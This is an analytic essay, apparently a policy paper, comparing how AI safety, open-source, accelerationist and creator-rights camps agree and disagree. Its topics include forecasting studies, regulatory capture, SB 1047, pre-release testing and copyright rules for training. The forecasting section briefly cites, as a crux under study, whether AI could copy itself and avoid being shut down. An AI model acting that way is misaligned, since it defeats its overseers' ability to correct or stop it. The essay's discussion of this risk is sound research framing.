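Groups representing artists, performers, writers and athletes launched the Human Artistry Campaign in March 2023 (Hollabaugh, 2023, *Human Artistry Campaign Formed To Encourage AI Principles*). A2IM, a trade body for more than 700 independent American record labels, gives the fullest version of the campaign's seven principles in *The Human Artistry Campaign*. The campaign starts by welcoming AI as part of a line of musical tools that runs from piano rolls to drum machines. It then demands that developers get permission and pay before they train on copyrighted work or imitate a performer's voice, and that they keep complete records of what they used. It also demands that governments create no new exemptions from copyright, and it wants creators to have a seat wherever officials make AI policy.

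One clause of this principle requires developers to make sure that the owners licensed all training content, "including content previously used by any pre-trained AIs they may adopt". A start-up that adapted an open-weight model to write advertising jingles would have to know that every song in the original training data had a licence, but developers who publish weights often don't disclose that data. Taken literally, the clause would make it unsafe to build on most open models, and the open-source camp exists to protect the freedom to do so.

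A second organisation, the Creators Coalition on AI, began with the film director Daniel Kwan. In HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, a founder promised to include YouTubers, podcasters and the skilled people who work around artists. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists its priorities as consent and payment for data, job protection, safeguards against deepfakes, and human authorship. Its founders distinguish people who want to do AI "fast" from people who want to do it "right". downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* reports that the founders first spent over six months talking to unions, guilds, studios and agencies, and they acknowledge the technology's "immense business potential". The coalition was still active in mid-2026, when Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)*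 (2026) began a series of quarterly updates on it.

The Human Artistry Campaign's seven principles don't include job protection, which reflects a division in the camp. Copyright often belongs to a label or studio, so a label could license its whole catalogue for AI training, meet all seven principles, and then hire fewer session musicians. Some artists are also on the other side of the main argument. Creative Commons published an open letter from professional artists who use generative AI in their work and think it lowers barriers for people without money or connections.

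### The table and the agreement shares

The table codes each camp on eight items, using the method researchers apply to interest groups. "Silent" means the camp's texts take no position. "Unclear" means they support conflicting positions, and it counts as silence in the shares. Two camps match on the gravest harm only if they name the same one. Both tables below are an original reading of these texts, without the second coder a published study would need.

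| Layer | Item | AI safety | Open-source | Accelerationist | Creator-rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Faster AI is good in itself | Against: Future of Life Institute | Silent: Mozilla | For: Andreessen | Against: PetaPixel |
| Deep core | Markets restrain companies better than governments do | Against: Justen | Against: Mozilla Foundation | For: Andreessen | Unclear: A2IM |
| Policy core | What the gravest harm is | Losing control of AI, up to extinction: Justen | Control of AI by a few: Mozilla | Delay: Andreessen | Use of people's work without consent: A2IM |
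| Policy core | Binding law should limit what developers do | For: Future of Life Institute | For: Mozilla Foundation | Against: Leicht | For: A2IM |
| Policy core | Anyone may publish and build on model weights | Silent: Future of Life Institute | For: Mozilla | For: Justen | Against, unless the data had licences: A2IM |
| Policy core | Training on copyrighted work requires permission | Silent: Future of Life Institute | Silent: Creative Commons | Silent: Andreessen | For: A2IM |
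| Secondary | Developers must disclose what they do | For: Future of Life Institute | For: Mozilla Foundation | Unclear: Leicht | For: A2IM |
| Secondary | Developers must guard against misuse | For: Future of Life Institute | For: Mozilla Foundation | Against: Andreessen | For: PetaPixel |

The deep core rows are the weakest. Andreessen wrote about energy, population and economics in general, while the other camps wrote about AI, so their broader convictions are inferred from what they say about AI. Every pair would have matched on an item about whether technology improves people's lives, since all four camps say it does, at least with safeguards.

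| Pair | Deep core | Policy core | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and open-source | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| AI safety and creator-rights | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Open-source and creator-rights | no shared items | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Open-source and accelerationist | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| AI safety and accelerationist | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Accelerationist and creator-rights | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

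Each layer has only one or two items, too few to justify percentages such as the 100, 50 and 100 that the AI safety and open-source camps would score. The pattern of agreement is more useful. Three camps agree on disclosure and safeguards, and the only policy core item they share is that binding law should limit developers. The accelerationists match another camp only once, with the open-source camp on weights.

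The shared item is also thin, because the camps want law to do different things. The AI safety camp wants it to stop a technology, the open-source camp wants it to break up or prevent monopolies, and the creator-rights camp wants it to enforce copyright. The safety and open-source camps would probably disagree about whether officials should be able to forbid a model's release.

The table uses Mozilla's positions to represent the open-source camp. If it used those of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz instead, the camp's mark on binding law would probably be "against". That one change would leave the camp agreeing with the accelerationists on two of the three policy core beliefs instead of one, and with the other two camps on none. Anyone counting on open-source support for regulation therefore needs to know which wing is offering it.

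Two gaps in the table could matter as much as the positions it records. Neither of the AI safety camp's statements mentions weights, although many of its members have argued for limits on releasing the most powerful models. If the table coded that silence as "against", the camp's policy core share with open source would fall to one in three, and its share with the creator-rights camp would rise to two in three. Only the creator-rights camp takes a position on its central demand, permission for training, so these texts don't show which of the others would support that camp if a bill traded away copyright for something they want more.

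### Facts and values

Some of these disputes would survive if everybody agreed on the facts. The Human Artistry Campaign holds that only people can create works with artistic meaning, and that owners should keep exclusive control of their work. Evidence about lost income affects how urgent that control is, but no forecast could show that songwriters have no right to refuse the use of their work. Justen quotes the founder of effective accelerationism, who posted as BasedBeffJezos, as calling himself a "post-humanist" who expects consciousness to pass into machines on its way to the stars. He and a member of the AI safety camp could both predict that machines will replace people and disagree completely about whether to welcome it.

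Andreessen's disagreement with the safety camp is mostly about facts. Suppose two officials both want only to save as many living people as possible. Both believe a one-year pause would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, but would also lead to 6 million deaths by delaying medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. The first official puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, so the pause saves 800 million lives on average and she supports it. The second puts it at 0.12 per cent, so the pause saves 4.8 million, fewer than the delay would kill, and he opposes it. Values also matter, because the pause looks worthwhile on either estimate if the officials also count people not yet born.

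Those two probabilities are real forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out why well-informed people disagree so much. The researchers recruited 22 participants. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Of the eleven sceptics, two were specialists and nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

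At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic saw a 0.10 per cent chance. At the end the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their views. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

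The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. The researchers rated each crux by its expected effect on people's views, so a test result that would shift someone by ten points but has a one in ten chance of happening counts for roughly one point. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

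The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including big falls in population or well-being, the concerned group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

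The researchers traced some of this to broader habits of thought. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal to others, including large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. In ACF terms, this would be a deep core difference if the same people reasoned this way about other subjects, which the researchers list as an open question. One reader who commented on the results offered a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record.

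An earlier and larger tournament gave much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not bring specialists and superforecasters materially closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so past accuracy does not show which group to believe.

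Events may be changing minds where argument did not. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that closed in June, found that both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 was more likely than not. Such an event is a much lower bar than extinction, but an official could act on the forecast.

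None of this tests accelerationists directly. The sceptics were mostly professional forecasters with no stake in the industry, who had volunteered to spend weeks on the question. People who earn their living from one side of the argument would probably change their views less.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on the future

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where people with opposite expectations of AI tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which five of the best-known writers on AI's future published in Asterisk that November. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written a first draft.

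Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The other two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will spread over decades. Kokotajlo's median forecast for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as they can, was 2030. Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least another 50 years.

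They nevertheless agreed on eleven points. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions. Governments should require developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection. Officials should build their own expertise. All five thought very rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, whether or not they thought it likely.

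This is encouraging about secondary beliefs, because people who expect very different futures wanted nearly the same rules for the present. But the eleven points leave out most of what divides the four camps, including whether anyone may publish model weights, whether developers need permission to train on people's work, and whether anyone should stop developing AI. One side may also drop the agreement about critical systems before the other, since the *AI 2027* side added that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI later, once somebody has rigorously shown it to be safe. The forecasts were also unstable. FutureSearch recounts that Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026.

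The five also did not come from opposite sides of the accelerationist divide. Narayanan had signed Mozilla's joint statement in 2023, so the agreement is better evidence that the safety camp can work with the civic wing of the open-source camp. A few months before the agreement, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team had called their main disagreement with the Princeton pair "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thought this would overturn the pair's calculations. The eleven points do not resolve that disagreement.

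### Do safety advocates and accelerationists see the same technology?

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay from autumn 2025, Leicht argued that these two camps, unlike their present allies, "share a fundamental understanding of the technology itself" and want to see its potential realised. He expected that as voters began to worry about jobs and children, groups with a poor grasp of the subject would take over AI politics and push both camps aside, so he urged the two to bargain with each other while they still could. If he is right, the table above is misleading, because it puts these two camps furthest apart.

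Their history supports him. In 1998 Yudkowsky was so enthusiastic about superhuman AI that he called reaching the singularity, the point at which machines surpass people, the "Interim Meaning of Life". According to Justen, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman ran a reading group on LessWrong's ideas when he was younger. Brockman later joined Andreessen's firm in backing the main accelerationist campaign fund. Both camps also expect AI to have enormous effects. Andreessen wrote of an "intelligence takeoff" that would expand human abilities beyond anything people have imagined. The Human Artistry Campaign, by comparison, treats AI as one of a series of technologies that includes the guitar pedal.

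But Andreessen and the safety camp agree about how big the change will be, and not much about what kind of change it is. He wrote that machines work for us, that people will always be the masters of technology, and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good technology becomes. Comparative advantage is the principle that even the most capable producer benefits from buying most things from others, because its own time is better spent on what it does best. On these points he is closer to the Human Artistry Campaign, or to Narayanan and Kapoor, than to anyone who signed the extinction statement. Safety advocates worry that the machines could stop working for us. BasedBeffJezos shares their picture of the technology but likes what they fear, so this agreement gives them nothing to bargain over.

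The other half of Leicht's claim is too sweeping as well. Some of the safety camp's allies, including Narayanan, have thought hard about the technology and disagree with the camp's forecasts. Others accept the forecasts, such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the superintelligence statement and helped found the Creators Coalition on AI. The common-ground statement supports audits even though its five authors don't agree on what AI will become, so people can agree on rules without a shared understanding of the technology.

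It hasn't been enough for cooperation, either. Leicht had hoped talks would let the two camps stop spending money against each other. By spring 2026 he was writing that the accelerationists' choices were making it "harder and harder to argue for a genuine alignment in the center". Their funders had singled out Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind what Leicht considered a moderate safety law, and the attacks had brought Bores donations and attention. The ACF would have predicted something like this when two camps disagree about the gravest harm and whether law should bind developers, regardless of what they both believe about AI's power.

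## What each camp means by capture, and which remedies divide them

All four camps warn about regulatory capture, but they disagree about who captures whom, and how. The safety and creator-rights camps think a captured government does too little to restrain AI companies. Accelerationists and much of the open-source camp think it imposes too many rules, which favor a few large companies over everyone else.

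Capture is hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss say an accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards what an industry wanted, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. People who allege capture in AI policy usually have some evidence that a company benefited but very little that it caused the result.

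### Who captures whom

The AI safety camp thinks companies persuade governments to leave them alone or to adopt rules too weak to matter. Companies do this by lobbying, paying for campaigns and hiring former officials, and they know more about their own models than any regulator does. The best-documented case is the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the Act, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. Later that year France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for developers of such models. Mistral, a French company that publishes open weights, had lobbied for light rules with help from Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become its adviser and a shareholder. The final Act still put binding duties on the largest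 models, so the companies got only part of what they wanted. An open-source advocate could describe Mistral's lobbying as a small company defending itself against rules that would have suited OpenAI.

In the United States, the safety camp points to political spending. Accelerationist donors set up Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, modeled on a cryptocurrency fund that had frightened politicians into friendly votes. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* doubted that this would work twice. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in, but many voters care about AI, and a candidate can benefit from being the fund's target. The fund's size is therefore better evidence of its donors' intent than of their control. Groups outside the safety camp make a similar charge. A joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, with backers including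 a teachers' union and the Algorithmic Justice League, warned against letting Big Tech "buy Washington and write the rules".

The open-source camp thinks large labs use safety rules to shut out their rivals. Its favourite evidence is Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, when he said that a new agency should license the most capable models, but that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. The worry is partly about fixed costs. If reports and audits cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.004 per cent. Anyone who publishes weights also cannot carry out some duties, such as monitoring every user or switching a model off.

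The camp's fullest recent statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 organisations signed in July, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. They warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers, and asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it.

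Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although this theory would expect them to want open models shut out. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to refuse. Signing may not have meant much. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group, reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic had been privately warning officials about distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by Chinese companies. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow remedies against the unlawful kind.

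Accelerationists think that some labs frighten governments into regulating because they expect to cope with the rules better than their competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known version of this charge on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

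Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that it preferred one federal standard to many state ones. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban came with no federal alternative.

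The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. Anthropic's annual revenue was then about $7 billion, 14 times the threshold, so the law applied to Anthropic but exempted nearly all the companies Anthropic was accused of trying to harm. But the same answer confirms that a company helped write the law that regulates it, which is what the safety camp means by capture. Sacks's claim about cause is weaker still. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and no single company could have prompted most of them.

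The dispute resurfaced in August 2026. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as leading to capture, that people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that which view is right depends on what a given rule contains. He added that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones.

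The evidence about fear shows how often AI companies talk about risk more clearly than it shows why. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. That count is consistent with either sincere concern or a calculated strategy. If the warnings were strategic, the strategy backfired, because critics blamed them for a federal order that June that took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days.

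Leicht suggested that Sacks chose the safety camp as his target because no Republican senators belonged to it, so attacking it carried no political risk. Had Sacks been as dismissive of people worried about jobs or children, he would have offended powerful members of his own party. Sacks's opponents made the same accusation against him. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while he shaped policy on it. Sacks denied any conflict.

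The creator-rights camp thinks that AI companies persuade governments to let them use creative work without paying. This doesn't require a captured regulator, because an exemption or government inaction is enough. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would lose the AI race to China if its developers could not train on copyrighted work. President Trump later dismissed Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, a day after the office published a draft report doubting that all such training was lawful. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said the timing was no coincidence, and Perlmutter sued to keep her job. In July Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from.

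This is suggestive, but the camp's argument has trouble with the public interest, which is Carpenter and Moss's starting point. If copyright law already allows training, officials who permit it are applying the law. Courts are still deciding whether it does.

### One word or one rule

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on a vague word. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness, often talking with each for hours. He listed 17 meanings, from introspection to a sense of where one's limbs are, and more than four in five people were surprised by the others' answers. Nearly all of them valued whatever they meant by the word, so nearly all could agree that conscious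 beings matter. Such an alliance grows as the word takes in more meanings, and its members tend to resist a precise definition, deliberately or out of habit, because a definition would split them into smaller groups. Critch reported the conversations from memory, and one reviewer who thought the idea valuable still voted against the post because of its method.

"Capture" fits this description only in part. The word lets people applaud the same sentence for incompatible reasons, but Critch's academics did not know they disagreed, whereas Sacks and Amodei know they do and say so in public. Their audience is more likely to be confused than they are. A legislator who hears four groups denounce capture may conclude that a majority supports some particular bill against it.

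Other alliances agree on the rule itself and differ in their reasons for wanting it. The economist Bruce Yandle described these in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article he wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed costly federal regulations, expecting industry to welcome his help in removing them, and found that some companies were afraid he would succeed. He explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal drink when the legal sellers were shut. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that scholars had since applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

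Andreessen applied it to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, with the safety camp as the Baptists and the heads of the large labs as the bootleggers. The pattern is more common than he acknowledged. Mozilla defends open weights on principle, while Nvidia profits by selling chips to the people who use them. Musicians want control over their work, while record labels want licensing income. Finding a bootlegger doesn't show whether the Baptists are right, because Sunday drinking does the same harm whoever profits from the ban.

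Allies who agree only on a word split up when somebody drafts a rule. Allies who support the same rule can stay together as long as it is profitable for the commercial partner, which in Yandle's view can change when technology or costs change.

### Testing the remedies

One way to check whether the camps agree on more than the word "capture" is to ask whether a remedy that would cure capture in one camp's sense would cause it in another's. The table gives the results for four remedies, and the reasons follow.

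| Remedy | Firms get weak rules (AI safety) | Rules shut out rivals (open-source) | Fear wins favours for a few labs (accelerationist) | Creative work goes unpaid (creator-rights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing or licensing | Cures, if the tester is independent | Causes | Causes | No effect |
| Transparency above a revenue threshold | Cures a little | Little effect | Disputed | No effect |
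| Developer liability | Cures, if it survives lobbying | Causes, for open weights | Disputed | No effect |
| Consent, payment and data disclosure | No effect | Causes | Causes | Cures |

#### Pre-release testing and licensing

The United States tried a version of pre-release testing in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that national security agencies would build a classified benchmark to decide which systems were "covered frontier models", and developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing.

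Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The administration finished its review framework by the start of August and showed it to selected companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

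Critics with opposing politics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. They included the progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The Internet Governance Project added that corporate customers might refuse any model that had not been through the review. Lawyers had expected the courts to prevent a mandatory system. Just Security argued that judges would block any permit system without a statute behind it, and that the order cited none. But the Commerce Department got much the same result through export controls, which Congress had created for another purpose.

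These critics worried about officials gaining control over companies, which is not what any of the four camps usually means by capture. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that an administration that controls a lab's access to revenue can extract concessions, and that reasonable concessions on safety might lead to others on speech. The Center for American Progress gave the example of a White House that secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and kept it from the Democrats.

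Safety groups drew the opposite lesson from the order. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and fellow campaigner Brendan Steinhauser urged Congress to make the reviews mandatory. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* explains that this was feasible because the order, though it ruled out licences, set up the benchmark that any licensing system would need.

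Sacks, by then out of government, said in August that an agency for AI would create long queues of models waiting for approval and give China an advantage. Kahn replied that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more federal rules than a frontier lab, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that large chains find compliance easier, but said the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The comparison is limited because only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, while thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant. Diners will hardly notice if rules deter one in twenty of those people, but losing one frontier AI company would matter much more.

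Officials could remove some of these problems by publishing the standards, testing every company against the same ones, working to a deadline and letting companies appeal to a judge. The Center for American Progress asked for such disclosure and judicial review. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, Amodei proposed testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

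Even a fair procedure leaves the open-source camp with a problem, because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. If testers examine an open model with its safeguards removed, it may fail where an equally capable closed model passes, and the rule will favour closed labs. If they examine both as released, they will approve models that users can quickly make dangerous. Amodei said testing should settle how risky open models are. The signatories of Nvidia's letter thought wider access helps defenders find and fix flaws. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a virus. Evidence could change either side's mind about that, but officials would still have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for openness.

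#### Transparency above a revenue threshold

Requiring only large companies to publish safety plans comes closest to passing the test. SB 53 is the model, and similar laws now exist elsewhere. Volunteer collectives and young companies don't have to publish anything, which removes most of the open-source camp's fear about fixed costs. Meta may well find the duty a nuisance, but it can afford to comply.

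The remedy is mild because it addresses the mildest form of weak regulation. A company still writes its own plan and can write a modest one, but outsiders can compare plans, notice when a company quietly drops a promise, and use the gap to argue for tougher rules. The threshold is based on revenue, so it could miss a well-funded lab that trains a very powerful model before selling anything. A threshold based on computing power or training costs would catch that lab, but also a university consortium with a large grant.

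Accelerationists were split. Some could accept this duty in one national law and object only to separate state versions. Sacks saw the state laws themselves as a product of fear. Creators gain nothing from safety plans because the plans don't have to mention training data.

#### Developer liability and SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, a scale that no released model had clearly reached. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down copies under their control, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks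 on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If a developer's failure caused harm, the state's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Liability appeals to the safety camp because it doesn't depend on a specialist agency that the industry could win over. A judge or jury hears the case after harm occurs, and the company, which knows its model best, has to decide in advance how careful to be. The open-source camp saw a legal risk that would last as long as somebody kept a copy of a model's weights, because a developer can't recall them once they are published.

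Wiener changed the bill repeatedly. He limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and he moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model, which protected small companies that adapted open ones. In August he accepted several amendments that Anthropic asked for. They removed a planned regulatory agency, lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care, and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

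Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people from Hollywood, in one of the earliest alliances between the safety and creator-rights camps. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI filed joint objections. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did equal harm.

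Every camp could see capture in this episode. In the safety camp's view, companies and investors killed a moderate bill that large majorities of legislators had passed. Accelerationists thought Anthropic had rewritten it to suit itself. But Yandle's theory predicts that the companies a rule protects will defend it, and three of the largest labs opposed this one, which makes it a poor example of incumbents shutting out rivals. The open-source objection is stronger. Even after the amendments, the bill would have made Meta's decision to publish weights legally riskier than OpenAI's decision to keep them private, and this would have affected everyone who builds on Meta's models.

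Newsom's veto also showed that exempting small developers can itself become a reason to reject a bill. Wiener had set the threshold high to protect them, and Newsom gave their exemption as his reason for the veto.

#### Consent, payment and disclosure for creative work

By late 2026 the three main jurisdictions had different starting points on whether developers need permission to train. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use", an exception to copyright for certain unlicensed uses. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library from millions of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, found for Meta in a case about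 books because the authors had presented little evidence of harm to their market. He wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful where it flooded the market with competing work. A judge in Delaware had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In March 2026 the White House said it believed that training does not infringe copyright, but recommended leaving the question to the courts.

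In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics, and that the mining exception did not cover this.

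Britain's government proposed a similar opt-out exception in December 2024, and more than a thousand musicians released a silent album in protest. Ministers later dropped the exception as their preferred option, so the existing law, which allows mining without permission only for non-commercial research, still applies. In November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court weakened copyright owners' position by ruling that a model that stores no copies of its training images is not an infringing copy. A company can therefore train such a model abroad and offer it in Britain, unless Getty's appeal changes the rule.

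The creator-rights camp wants AI developers to get permission for the work they use and to pay for it. If legislators everywhere required this, they would end capture as that camp defines it, but would probably cause capture as the open-source camp defines it. Anthropic could survive a $1.5 billion settlement, but a collective like EleutherAI could not have paid for a hundredth of the books it covered. The companies best able to license whole catalogues are the ones the open-source camp already fears. A permission rule would also strengthen the largest labels and publishers, which own the catalogues.

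Disclosure is harder to classify. The two camps agree on it in principle, since the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires it, but a developer that discloses before others exposes itself to lawsuits. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed a collection of books called Books3 among the training data, and writers who sued Meta quoted the paper against it. Meta's account of the data for Llama 2 was far vaguer. Requiring closed labs to disclose as well would end this disadvantage for open ones. The EU has gone some way towards that with its AI Act, which excuses developers of most open models from several documentation duties but still requires them to summarize their training content.

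A compulsory licence for AI training could help with payment. Under American law, anyone may record a cover of a released song if they pay a set fee. A similar scheme for training, with fees that rose with revenue, would let a small open project start for almost nothing. But the Human Artistry Campaign would have to give up its main demand, because rights holders cannot refuse a compulsory licence. Performers could be tempted by a different bargain, in which Congress preempted state AI laws and passed the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital copies of people's voices and faces, though this would give novelists nothing.

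### What every camp could accept

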